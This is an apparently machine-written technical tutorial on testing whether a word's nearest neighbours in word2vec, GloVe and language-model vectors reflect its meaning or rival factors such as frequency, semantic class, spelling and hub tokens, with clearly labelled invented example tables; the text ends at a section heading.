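# Testing whether a word's nearest neighbours reflect its meaning or its frequency, class and spelling

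## What a word's nearest neighbours can and cannot show

A word representation is a vector, a list of numbers that a language model or a simpler program learns from text and assigns to a word. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, so researchers often inspect a word by listing its nearest neighbours, the words whose vectors are closest to its own. If the neighbours of "grief" include "sorrow", "widow" and "funeral", the model may well represent the concept of grief, but the list alone does not establish this. Words can also be neighbours because they are equally common, belong to the same broad category or share letters.

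### How a word gets its vector

The underlying idea is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur near the same words. Someone who has never met the word "ongchoi", but reads that people sauté it with garlic and serve it over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

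The crudest way to turn this into numbers is to count how often each other word appears within a few words of a given word in a large body of text. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin give, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times and "computer" twice, while "digital" has "pie" nearby 5 times and "computer" 1,670 times. The counts for a word form a very long vector, with one position for every word in the vocabulary.

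Word2vec, a program from 2013 that is still in wide use, arrives at a much shorter vector by prediction. It gives every word random numbers to begin with and then reads through the text. For each pair of words it estimates the probability that the second, c, is a real neighbour in the text of the first, w:

P(real | w, c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

Here c · w is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results. When the program processes "tablespoon of apricot jam", it shifts the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" so that this probability rises. It also draws a few words at random, such as "aardvark", and shifts the vectors so that their probability falls. Words that occur in the same surroundings are shifted in similar ways, so their vectors end up close together, even though no one gives the program any definitions. The vectors usually have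 between 50 and 1,000 numbers, none with a clear interpretation of its own.

Word2vec's representations are static: each word has one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Current language models also start with a static vector for each token (a whole word or a piece of one), but each layer then alters it based on the surrounding text, producing contextual representations. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual example of "bank", which starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river and a sentence about a deposit, and ends with two very different ones. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) examined three earlier language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and found that a single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors, on average. A claim about the nearest neighbours of "grief" in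 a language model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer and, above the input layer, the sentences in which the word appeared.

### Cosine similarity and the neighbourhood

To find neighbours one needs a measure of closeness, and the usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose vectors had only two entries, with "grief" as (3, 4), "sorrow" as (8, 6) and "carburettor" as (4, −3). Their lengths are 5, 10 and 5. The cosine of "grief" and "sorrow" is (24 + 24) / (5 × 10) = 0.96, so the two point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of "grief" and "carburettor" is (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so they are at right angles. Halving the vector for "sorrow" to (4, 3) would leave its cosine with "grief" at 0.96, because the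 cosine depends only on direction.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that frequent words have longer count vectors, so a raw dot product would favour them. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the vectors' lengths. Using real counts for three context words ("pie", "data" and "computer"), they obtain a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information". The division removes the effect of length, but frequency can still influence the cosine because it can affect a vector's direction too.

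A word's neighbourhood is the k other words in the vocabulary whose vectors have the highest cosine with its own. For "frog", one set of vectors from GloVe, another static method, gives "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus", four of which are scientific names for groups of frogs.

Every word has ten nearest neighbours, even in a space of random vectors, so the existence of neighbours is not evidence of any structure in the space. The same cosine similarity can also mean different things in different models. Ethayarajh found that in GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen words is almost 1. If random pairs averaged 0.99, a pair with a cosine of 0.95 would be less similar than average.

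### The inference and its rivals

The inference being tested is that a model represents a word's concept if the word's nearest neighbours are related to it in meaning. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) lists the five nearest neighbours of several words in a small comparison of text models. For "football" they are "baseball", "basketball", "Football", "hockey" and "occer"; for "France" they are "Spain", "Italy", "Paris", "Germany" and "French". The lists are adequate for the paper's purpose, which is to check that the vectors group tokens sensibly. They are much weaker evidence that a model has a concept of football, because the neighbours are three other team sports, the same word with a capital letter, and what looks like the end of "soccer". We would also need to know how different the list for "baseball" is.

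Frequency is the least visible of the rival explanations, since nothing in a printed list reveals how common its words are. Psychologists measure it on the Zipf scale:

Zipf value = log₁₀(occurrences per million words) + 3

Equally common words can have similar vectors for reasons other than meaning. Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, could tell frequent from rare words by their vectors alone, and *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that average cosine similarity varies with frequency in three static embedding methods. Word frequency can be measured on the Zipf scale, where a value of 3 means once per million words and each further point is a tenfold increase. In British television subtitles, "beanstalk" is near 3, "dirt" near 4 and "bedroom" near 5.

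Semantic class, the broad category a word belongs to, is harder to dismiss because it is part of meaning. "Grief" is an emotion word, and emotion words appear in similar sentences because people feel, hide and are overcome by emotions. A model could learn this pattern and place all emotion words together without learning how grief differs from shame. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) reports that in the trained input vectors of the language model Mistral Nemo, numbers, professions and animals each tend to lie closer together, though the space as a whole has little visible structure.

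A word's nearest neighbours can also reflect its surface form, which includes its spelling, length, parts and division into tokens. Some methods build form in. FastText, an extension of word2vec, makes a word's vector by adding up vectors for the word itself and for its short runs of letters. With runs of three and markers for the word's edges, "grief" and "brief" each break into five pieces and share three of them. Other models pick up form from training. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that tokens that are the nearest neighbour of many others anchor clusters of capitalised and inflected variants. *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports clusters that join "review" to "Review" and "shows" to "showed", alongside true near-synonyms such as "rapid" and "quickly". In an extreme case, *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* also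 made vectors from pictures of the written tokens, and these formed prominent clusters that corresponded to token length.

The following ten neighbours of "grief" and all the Zipf values are invented. "Grief" has a Zipf value of 4.1, and "similar frequency" means a Zipf value within 0.5 of that.

| Neighbour (invented) | Zipf value (invented) | Similar frequency | Emotion word | Shared letters | Related to grief in particular |
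|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorrow | 3.5 | no | yes | no | yes |
| griefs | 2.0 | no | yes | yes | same word |
| sadness | 3.8 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| relief | 4.5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| shame | 4.4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| funeral | 4.5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| belief | 4.4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| jealousy | 3.7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| widow | 3.9 | yes | no | no | yes |
| outcome | 4.3 | yes | no | no | no |

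All ten words have at least one "yes" under a rival explanation, including "sorrow", "sadness", "funeral" and "widow", which would satisfy a sympathetic reader that the list reflects meaning. Thousands of English words are about as common as "grief", so similar frequency can hardly explain on its own why "funeral" and "widow" are on the list and the rest of those words are not. Class explains "sorrow" and "sadness" better, because there are far fewer emotion words to choose from. This list alone cannot show how much each explanation contributed, so the neighbourhoods of other words have to be examined too.

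### "Concept-specific" is a comparison

A feature of a target word's neighbourhood is concept-specific if the neighbourhoods of suitably matched reference words lack it. A reference word resembles the target in stated respects, such as frequency, but lacks the meaning under test. The definition deliberately leaves the choice of reference words open. Until someone names them, "the neighbourhood of 'grief' is concept-specific" is neither true nor false, just as "grief is more common" is neither true nor false until someone adds "than remorse".

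Suppose, as an invented example, that a list of words related to grief, taken from an independent source, contains "sorrow", "sadness", "funeral", "widow", "anguish", "pain", "tears" and "loss", and that four of the ten nearest neighbours of "grief" are on it. If the reference words are "outcome" and "belief", which are both about as common as "grief", none of their neighbours is on the list and the claim comes out true. If the reference words are "shame" and "jealousy", four of the ten neighbours of each are on the list ("sorrow", "sadness", "anguish" and "pain") and the claim comes out false. The vector for "grief" is the same in both cases, so the different results come from the choice of reference words.

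Once the reference words are fixed, whether the claim holds is a fact about the vectors, not a matter of taste. But a claim that holds only when the reference word is "outcome" is weak, and if the writer doesn't state the reference words, readers may assume a stronger claim.

### Similarity and association

"Related in meaning" also covers two relations, similarity and association. Grief and sorrow are similar because they are the same kind of thing and share most of their features. Grief and a funeral are associated because they occur together, but one is a feeling and the other a ceremony. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) illustrates the distinction with cars, which are similar to bikes and associated with petrol.

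Association and similarity overlap heavily. Hill and colleagues took a database in which people had written down the first related word that came to mind for each of 5,000 cues, and compared the strength of each association with the two words' closeness in WordNet, a dictionary arranged by category. The rank correlation was 0.65. But more than a tenth of the associated pairs, including "refrigerator" and "food", scored below 0.25 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A few pairs, such as "wiggle" and "giggle", were linked mainly by sound, so a list of related words taken from such a database may include some that aren't related in meaning. All the models that Hill and colleagues tested captured association better than similarity, though they tested only models available in 2014.

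The kind of relation that dominates a word's nearest neighbours depends partly on settings unrelated to the word, such as the size of the context window. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment by Levy and Goldberg with the word "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. When word2vec learned from two words on either side, the nearest neighbours were other fictional schools, which are members of the same class. With five words on either side, they were the associated words "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood".

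Neighbours that are similar in meaning to "grief" will mostly be emotion words, which the class explanation also predicts. "Funeral" and "widow" are not emotion words, so class cannot account for them, and they are better evidence that something specific to grief has shaped the vector. But they show only that "grief" tends to appear with such words in the training text, and a model could capture that pattern and still fail to distinguish grief from mourning.

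### Three claims of different strength

Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. The most modest claim is that a word's vector carries some meaning, and a result better than chance is enough to support it. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the token vectors of the language model RoBERTa into 200 clusters, read the clusters by hand and tested them against five measures from psychology, including pleasantness, concreteness and the age at which people learn a word. They found a wide variety of semantic information and concluded that it rules out some hypotheses on which such models store no word meanings.

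Schnabel and colleagues set a somewhat harder test. They showed people a word, its two nearest neighbours and an "intruder" of similar frequency from further down the neighbour list, and asked which word did not belong. For all six kinds of vector they tried, people did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Frequency is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but class still might. In the example they print, the intruder among "finally", "eventually" and "immediately" is "put", which people can reject simply because it is a verb.

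A second claim is that a word's vector carries its semantic class. *Probing for Semantic Classes* (2019) tested this by predicting a word's classes from its vector, and the predictions were good for meanings that were not too rare. The right comparison for this claim is with words from other classes, so a vector for "grief" would pass even if it showed only that the word means some unpleasant emotion.

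Testing the third claim, that the vector carries this concept, requires reference words from the same class. For "grief", these could be "shame" and "jealousy", matched for frequency and checked for shared spelling. Passing the first two tests does not predict passing this one. The third claim also does not imply the second, because a neighbourhood of "funeral", "widow" and "coffin" would be particular to grief but include no emotion words.

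To test the third claim, a researcher first extracts the vectors and chooses a similarity measure. They then choose reference words that match the target in frequency, class and surface form, and fix the list of related words before looking at any neighbours. Next, they find the k nearest neighbours of the target and of each reference word, and count how many of each word's neighbours are on the list. Finally, they test whether the target's count exceeds the reference words' counts by more than chance would explain, and judge the result considering how closely the reference words matched the target.

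## How word frequency affects the neighbours a word gets

Two words with the same meaning would still get different vectors if one were much more common than the other. Training adjusts a common word's vector more often and in more varied contexts, and both differences affect the vector's direction. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so a word's frequency can influence which words become its neighbours.

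Much of the evidence comes from experiments on static vectors and BERT between 2015 and 2022. These experiments are still the clearest demonstrations of cause and effect, but they are out of date as descriptions of current models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found a less simple pattern in larger language models.

### How training lets frequency in

Word2vec shows the steps most clearly. For each pair of words w and c that occur together in the text, it updates w's vector like this:

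new w = w + η × (1 − P(real | w, c)) × c

Here η is a small step size and P is the program's current estimate. For each randomly drawn word n, the program subtracts η × P(real | w, n) × n. By the end of training, a word's vector is its random starting vector plus a weighted sum of context vectors, minus a weighted sum of vectors for randomly drawn words.

A rare word's neighbours are partly accidental because its vector receives few updates in training. "Grief", with an invented Zipf value of 4.1, would occur about 6,300 times in a corpus of 500 million words, while "griefs", with an invented value of 2.0, would occur 50 times. After so few updates, the random starting vector may still make up a noticeable part of the final vector for "griefs", and the 50 contexts may come from a handful of unrepresentative texts.

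Very common words occur in so many contexts that their sums start to resemble an average over the whole corpus, and therefore each other. Two common words can share a large component that has little to do with what either word means.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could change a neighbourhood. Suppose every vector has a meaning part of length 1 and, at right angles to it, a shared part that is longer in more common words. The shared part has length 1 in "grief", 2 in "outcome" and 0 in "keening", a rare word for wailing over the dead. The meaning parts of "grief" and "outcome" are unrelated, with a cosine of 0, while those of "grief" and "keening" have a cosine of 0.8. The full cosines are then:

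cos(grief, outcome) = (1 × 2 + 0) / (√2 × √5) ≈ 0.63

cos(grief, keening) = (1 × 0 + 0.8) / (√2 × 1) ≈ 0.57

"Outcome" is the nearer neighbour of "grief", although their meanings are unrelated. If the shared part were equally long in every word's vector, it would raise all the cosines without changing their order, so "grief" would keep the same neighbours. A high average cosine is therefore not a problem in itself, because frequency distorts a neighbourhood only when it affects some candidates more than others.

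The number of updates also matters in language models, although they learn differently. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) point out in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* that a token's input vector cannot change unless the token occurs in the current batch of text. Most language models also have an output vector for each token, which they compare with the last layer's result to predict the next token. Some models use one set of vectors for both purposes. Output vectors change at every step, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of all the others. A rare token's output vector therefore changes mainly in response to predictions where another token was correct.

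### What researchers observed in static vectors and BERT

Schnabel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell rare words from frequent ones by their vectors. They first scaled all the vectors to the same length, so the classifier could use only direction. They moved the boundary between "rare" and "frequent" from 100 occurrences to 50,000 and balanced the two groups so that guessing would be right half the time. The classifier did better than guessing with all six kinds of vector, and with GloVe it was almost perfect for boundaries up to 1,000 occurrences. The direction that best separated the two groups changed gradually as the boundary rose, which suggests that the vectors encode frequency as a smooth scale.

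GloVe and word2vec did best in Schnabel and colleagues' tests of word meaning, but their vectors contained very different amounts of frequency information after training on the same text. Schnabel and colleagues concluded that most of this difference must come from the methods rather than from how differently frequent and rare words are used, which any good vector might reflect.

They also found the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each word in a standard set of word pairs, then averaged the frequency ranks of the neighbours at each position. Nearer neighbours were, on average, more common words. The published plot covers only one of the six kinds of vector. The result could also reflect meaning rather than frequency, because if the test words were mostly common, the words closest to them in meaning might be common too.

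*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* examines static vectors from word2vec, GloVe and FastText, all trained on the English Wikipedia of 2021. The researchers sorted the words into bins by frequency and drew 500 random pairs for each combination of bins. With all three methods, the average cosine was highest when both words were very frequent. Only with GloVe did words of about the same frequency have moderate to high similarity, whatever that frequency was, while a word with a million occurrences and a word with a hundred had low similarity. A GloVe neighbourhood is therefore particularly likely to contain words about as common as the target.

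The main result for contextual vectors is that cosine appears to understate how similar in meaning two uses of a frequent word are. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. "Carry", for example, means one thing with camping gear and another with sound over water. The researchers took the word's vector in each sentence from BERT's last four layers, and counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. They then divided the pairs into ten groups by the word's frequency. In the most frequent group, the experts had labelled 54% of the pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above 0.8.

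The cosine fell with frequency even among pairs that the experts had given the same label. Common words tend to have more senses, which could lower their cosines, but the cosine still fell with frequency after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses, the part of speech and the form of the word. They suggest that a common word's vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten sentences and measured the radius of the smallest ball that contained the word's ten vectors. The correlation between the radius and the logarithm of the word's frequency was 0.62.

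Frequent words look too similar in static vectors and too dissimilar in BERT. These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The 54% and 25% figures come from comparing a word with itself in two sentences, which would be meaningless for static vectors because a word's cosine with itself is always 1. The bins of random pairs compare two different words. A common word's contextual vectors can be widely scattered around their centre even when the centres for two common words are close together.

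In a second dataset, Zhou and colleagues also compared different words in context, which people had rated for similarity on a scale from 1 to 10. Cosine again fell with frequency, even after they accounted for the ratings, although frequency alone explained only 6% of the variation. The kind of vector must therefore matter as well as the kind of comparison. Scatter is a likely reason, because if each occurrence of a word lies far from the word's centre, its cosines with other words will tend to fall too. Whatever the reason, a researcher cannot assume that an effect found in static vectors will have the same direction in contextual ones.

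### Experiments that changed the training text

The observations so far don't show whether frequency itself shapes the vectors or whether frequent words differ in some other way. Two groups of researchers investigated this by changing the text the vectors were learned from.

Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, split words into copies that differed only in frequency. If the word was "cat", they replaced about half of its occurrences in Wikipedia, chosen at random, with the invented word CAT_1, about a quarter with CAT_2, about an eighth with CAT_3, and so on. All the copies appeared in the same kinds of context, so nothing in the text distinguished their meanings. They did this for nine words, including "lawsuit", "squad" and "the", and trained one version of word2vec on the altered text.

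The direction of a word's vector shifted steadily as its copies became rarer. If frequency made no difference, the copies would all have pointed in roughly the same direction. For "the", which was common enough for 18 copies, the cosine between the most common copy and each of the others fell with each rarer copy. The vectors also grew longer roughly in proportion to frequency, at a rate that depended on the word.

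This is direct evidence that frequency can change a vector's direction when the contexts stay the same. But it comes from a single model with one group of settings and only a few words. It also can't separate the effect of frequency from that of the amount of training, because the program updates a rarer copy fewer times. Wilson and Schakel compared the copies with each other, so the experiment does not show how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours would have changed.

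They also added a meaningless word, VOID, at random places in the text until it made up one word in 200, and then split it into copies in the same way. The more common copies had vectors about 2.5 units long, whatever their frequency. The rarer copies, from VOID_7 onwards, were roughly at right angles to one another, as random vectors would be, because there were too few examples to give them a stable direction. Yet going by the size of the corpus, VOID_7 must have occurred nearly 19,000 times. The number of examples a word needs for a reliable vector therefore depends on how varied its contexts are.

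VOID had a small but clearly non-zero vector, rather than the zero vector one might expect of a meaningless word. Cosine similarity measures angles from the zero point, so it counts this background direction as part of a word's meaning. Wilson and Schakel suggested moving the zero point to VOID, which is similar to centring, one of several corrections for frequency.

The second manipulation removed meaning from the entire corpus. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random and trained the three methods again, so every word kept its frequency but had arbitrary contexts. If frequency had no influence, the average cosine would have been the same for every combination of frequency bins. Instead, words with about 10,000 occurrences or more had high similarity to each other, and similarity dropped for other combinations in a way that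 differed between methods. Four more shuffles gave the same qualitative result, as did using straight-line distance instead of the cosine.

The researchers then looked for the two directions in which the vectors differed most. Both were closely associated with frequency in the real corpus, and even more clearly in the shuffled one. They also tracked word2vec across passes through the shuffled text and concluded that the vectors of rare words had probably moved very little by the end of the first pass. By the last pass, frequency was the strongest pattern in the data. The effect also appeared in all 78 combinations of settings they tried, which varied features such as the window size and the number of randomly drawn words.

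Common words looked similar even in the shuffled corpus, where no word was related to any other, so real relatedness cannot explain the pattern. This also matters for measures of social bias that rely on these similarities. But the experiment does not show how large the effect is in ordinary text, where real contexts also influence the vectors. It also measured average similarity over random pairs, while a word's ten nearest neighbours are the few words most similar to it. A shift in the average may or may not change which words those are.

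### Language models studied in 2025 and 2026

Papadimitriou and Prince followed the vocabulary vectors of two open language models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, through 339 saved stages of training. At each stage they tested whether words with similar vectors also had similar frequencies, measured by rank and by raw count. The most common word and the third most common are 2 apart in rank but 2.3 billion apart in raw count in the web text they used.

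The vectors' match to frequency rank grew steadily throughout training, while their match to raw counts rose and fell without a clear trend. A few words are so common that their counts swamp all other differences, which is a good reason to work with ranks or with a logarithmic measure such as the Zipf value. The vectors' match to human ratings of word similarity was close to its final level within 10,000 of Pythia's roughly 143,000 training steps, but the influence of frequency kept growing long after that.

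These models also keep traces of their random start. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups of 100 and compared the distances between words before and after training. Every trace of the starting arrangement had disappeared only among the 100 most common words. They did not run this test on less common words, but a word like "grief", well outside the top 1,000, would presumably keep some trace as well. Their data can't show whether frequency is the cause, because the most common words are mostly grammatical words such as "the" and "of", which may behave differently for other reasons.

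Later in training, the large majority of the word pairs that moved closest together were a rare technical noun and its plural. A rare word's nearest neighbours may therefore be mostly its own inflected forms, which would make the effects of frequency and spelling hard to separate for rare words.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, measured how far each token's input vector moved from its own average position during training, leaving out the earliest stages. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between this distance and the logarithm of frequency. The pattern was weak or absent in two EuroBERT models, with correlations of −0.2 and 0.1. The neighbours of a rare token therefore probably depend more on the exact point at which training stopped, which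 is easy to check by comparing checkpoints if a model's developers have released several. One weakness of the measure is that it uses straight-line distance, so a short vector can move less than a long one even when its direction changes just as much.

Bernas and colleagues cite earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors, whereas Wilson and Schakel found that more frequent words have longer ones. Both may be right, because Wilson and Schakel held the contexts fixed, but in ordinary text common words also appear in more varied contexts. When Wilson and Schakel kept a word's frequency constant and put more and more of its occurrences in random places, its vector became shorter. The disagreement affects a word's neighbours only if a researcher uses the dot product or straight-line distance instead of the cosine.

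Some language models also have positions in their vectors that favour common tokens. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for positions in the last layer that had extreme values for at least half of 50,000 text samples. Pythia 12B had 36 of these "outlier dimensions" among 5,120. When they set these to zero, the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only these 36 positions and set the others to zero, the model predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the". Five of the eight models tested behaved roughly this way, while OPT, Gemma and StableLM differed in various ways.

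Macocco and colleagues studied predictions, not neighbourhoods, but their results suggest two ways outlier dimensions could affect a word's neighbours. These dimensions have extreme values for most inputs, so they contribute heavily to the cosine between any two last-layer vectors, whatever the words mean. The values of the tokens' output vectors in these dimensions also often correlate with frequency, which could make common tokens look more alike. How much either effect changes a list of neighbours would have to be measured for each model.

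### Hubs and how to count them

A word can be in another word's neighbourhood simply because it is in almost everyone's. To find such hubs, one counts the number of lists in which each word x appears:

N_k(x) = the number of words that have x among their k nearest neighbours

Each word's neighbour list has k places, so N_k, the number of lists a word appears in, averages exactly k over the vocabulary. When k = 10, the average is ten lists, so a word that appears in hundreds is suspicious.

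Hubs can arise without any similarity in meaning, because distances between points can become almost equal in spaces with many dimensions. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) illustrate this with random points in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. In 3 dimensions, some points are close together and others far apart, but in 300 dimensions nearly all the distances are around 25 and none is below 20. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, even though it is not close to any of them.

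Nielsen and colleagues counted hubs in five open language models. They used lists of ten (k = 10) and counted anything that appeared in at least 100 lists as a hub. They made two comparisons that are easy to confuse. One was between contexts and tokens. For each of 50,000 passages, they listed the ten tokens to which the model gave the highest probability of coming next. The hubs in these lists, called prediction hubs, were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, and more frequent hubs tended to appear in more lists. This is reasonable, because common tokens often do come next. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time on one collection of texts, compared with 28% for other predictions.

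The other comparison was of tokens with each other, using the output vectors. This is much closer to a neighbourhood test, and the relationship with frequency disappeared. The table gives both results. The figures for vocabulary hubs use straight-line distance between vectors scaled to the same length, which produces the same neighbours as cosine similarity. Ranges cover frequencies from three collections of text.

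| Model | Prediction hubs: correlation with frequency | Vocabulary hubs: number | Vocabulary hubs: most lists containing one hub | Vocabulary hubs: correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.70 to 0.72 | 213 | 480 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| OLMo | 0.70 to 0.74 | 2 | 153 | too few hubs |
| OPT | 0.69 to 0.76 | 131 | 17,868 | −0.13 to 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.70 to 0.79 | 42 | 5,908 | −0.18 (one collection) |
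| Llama 3 | 0.63 to 0.69 | 157 | 9,633 | −0.13 |

The correlations for vocabulary hubs ranged from −0.45 to 0.05 with straight-line distance between unscaled vectors. Most of these hubs were non-words, including long runs of spaces, scraps of computer code, padding markers, and fragments such as "neighb" and "disappe". Nielsen and colleagues leave the cause open. One possibility is that tokens that almost never occur receive nearly the same updates to their output vectors, so they end up in the same region whatever they stand for.

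The results show that matching words for frequency won't remove this kind of distortion. A researcher could choose reference words exactly as common as "grief" and still find the same stray tokens in every list. The results don't rule out an effect of frequency on vocabulary neighbourhoods in language models, because the correlations were calculated only among the hubs, and many of those never occurred in the texts that supplied the frequencies.

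The table also shows how much models differ. OLMo had two vocabulary hubs, neither of them extreme, while a single token in OPT appeared in 17,868 lists. The number of hubs can also change during training, so a model's design alone does not determine it. By the same count, Pythia had no vocabulary hubs at step 16,000, 8 at step 64,000 and 213 by the end of training.

### Two diagnostics to run first

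Two quick checks on the vectors as a whole show whether frequency or hubs are likely to be a serious problem in the model. They are worth running before examining any particular target word.

The first check is the correlation between a word's log frequency and that of its neighbours. The researcher draws several hundred words, spread evenly over the frequency scale so that rare words don't dominate the sample, and finds the k nearest neighbours of each. They then average the Zipf values of each word's neighbours and correlate these averages with the words' own Zipf values. For the invented neighbours of "grief" in the earlier table, the average is 3.9, close to the 4.1 of "grief". The table below adds four more words, and all its figures are invented.

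| Word | Zipf value (invented) | Average Zipf value of its ten neighbours (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| keening | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| remorse | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| grief | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| outcome | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| time | 6.2 | 5.0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99. Five words are far too few for a real check, but a strong correlation in a proper sample would mean that words tend to have neighbours about as common as themselves. Reference words would then have to match the target closely in frequency for a fair comparison. A strong correlation wouldn't prove that the neighbours are unrelated in meaning, since words related in meaning may also be similarly common. Retraining a small static model on shuffled text would show how much of the correlation remains without meaning, but this is impractical for a large language model.

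A weak correlation doesn't rule out a frequency effect either. If common words were close to every word, the right-hand column might be about 5 for all five words, and the correlation would be near zero even though frequency had shaped every list. It therefore makes sense to also compare the neighbours' average Zipf value with the average for the whole vocabulary.

The frequencies should come from text that resembles the model's training data. Nielsen and colleagues found that the correlation for Pythia's prediction hubs on one collection was 0.71 with frequencies from that collection, but only 0.25 with frequencies from a collection of books. Part of this gap may exist because the books were entirely in lower case, so tokens like "The" had a frequency of zero.

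The second check is the hub count. The researcher finds the neighbours of every word in the vocabulary, calculates N_k for each word, and looks up the values for the target's neighbours. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "outcome" appears in 240 neighbour lists, while the other nine neighbours of "grief" each appear in between 3 and 31. "Outcome" was the one neighbour with no connection to "grief" in class, spelling or meaning, and its presence can now be explained by its closeness to a great many words. It should therefore carry little weight as evidence about "grief", whatever result the researcher hoped for.

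The count depends on which items can be neighbours. If the vocabulary includes code fragments and runs of spaces, these may take places that would otherwise go to words. Removing them changes every list in which they appeared, so the researcher has to repeat the count. The researcher can also correlate N_k with log frequency across the whole vocabulary. A clearly positive correlation suggests that common words are taking up too many places in the lists, and a correction for frequency may help. If the correlation is weak or negative but some counts are still very high, the researcher should read through the hubs, because they are probably stray tokens that frequency matching would not catch.

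## Extracting the word vectors and choosing a similarity measure

A language model with 32 layers has an input vector for "grief", often a separate output vector, and 32 more vectors for every sentence in which the word appears. Each can give the word different neighbours. The researcher has to choose among them, and whatever the choice, the neighbours will partly reflect something other than meaning.

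### Input table, output table or hidden state

The simplest source is the input embedding table, which has one vector per token. It needs no sentences, so the choice of context can't affect the result, and it does surprisingly well. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and grouped them automatically by their vectors in more than 40 models. They scored agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The input tables averaged about 0.45, and the best hidden layers about 0.55. This gap may be slightly exaggerated, because they picked each model's best layer after seeing the scores. The categories were also broad, so a good score does not show that the vectors separate closely related meanings, such as grief and shame.

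The input table's main weakness is that its vectors partly reflect surface form. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) excluded the table from its study of word similarity for this reason. The table also gives a word the same vector in every context, so it cannot separate the word's senses.

The output table suits questions about what a model will predict next. It is risky for studying neighbourhoods, because in some models stray tokens appear in thousands of words' neighbour lists.

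A hidden state is the vector at a word's position after a given layer. It is the best choice for most claims about how a model represents a word's meaning, because the later layers use it as input. But it also depends on the surrounding sentence, so a neighbour may reflect the sentence instead of the word.

### Which layer

The last layer is usually a poor source of word vectors, though it is a common default. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tested ten models on 58 properties of words, including pleasantness, concreteness and frequency. At each layer they fitted a linear regression to predict a property from the words' vectors, then subtracted the score that the same procedure reached with shuffled values. The last layer was never the best for any combination of model and property. In decoder models, which read from left to right and predict the next token, fewer than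 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. The evidence is weaker for encoder models such as BERT, which read the whole text at once, because the figure was 7% with the subtraction but 30% without it.

The layers where frequency was easiest to predict came earlier than those for pleasantness or concreteness. When the words had some context, though, the frequency scores stayed at 80–90% of their peak through much of the network, so any layer a researcher would want to use, including a later one, presumably still contains a good deal of frequency information. A regression can also use information that barely affects the cosine, so the best layer for a regression may not give the best neighbours.

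Schiekiera and colleagues ran a test that is closer to a neighbourhood comparison. They asked eight models to choose, from 16 candidates, the two words most closely related to a cue. Each cue had 313 trials, enough to cover every other word in a vocabulary of 5,000 nouns. They then measured how well the similarities between words' choice patterns matched the cosines between their hidden states. The match was best about 30% of the way through the network when the word appeared in a short prompt, and at about 72% when they averaged the word's vectors over 50 natural sentences. In a 32-layer model, these would be roughly layers 10 and 23, so the layer and the context have to be chosen together.

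### Alone, in a carrier sentence or in natural text

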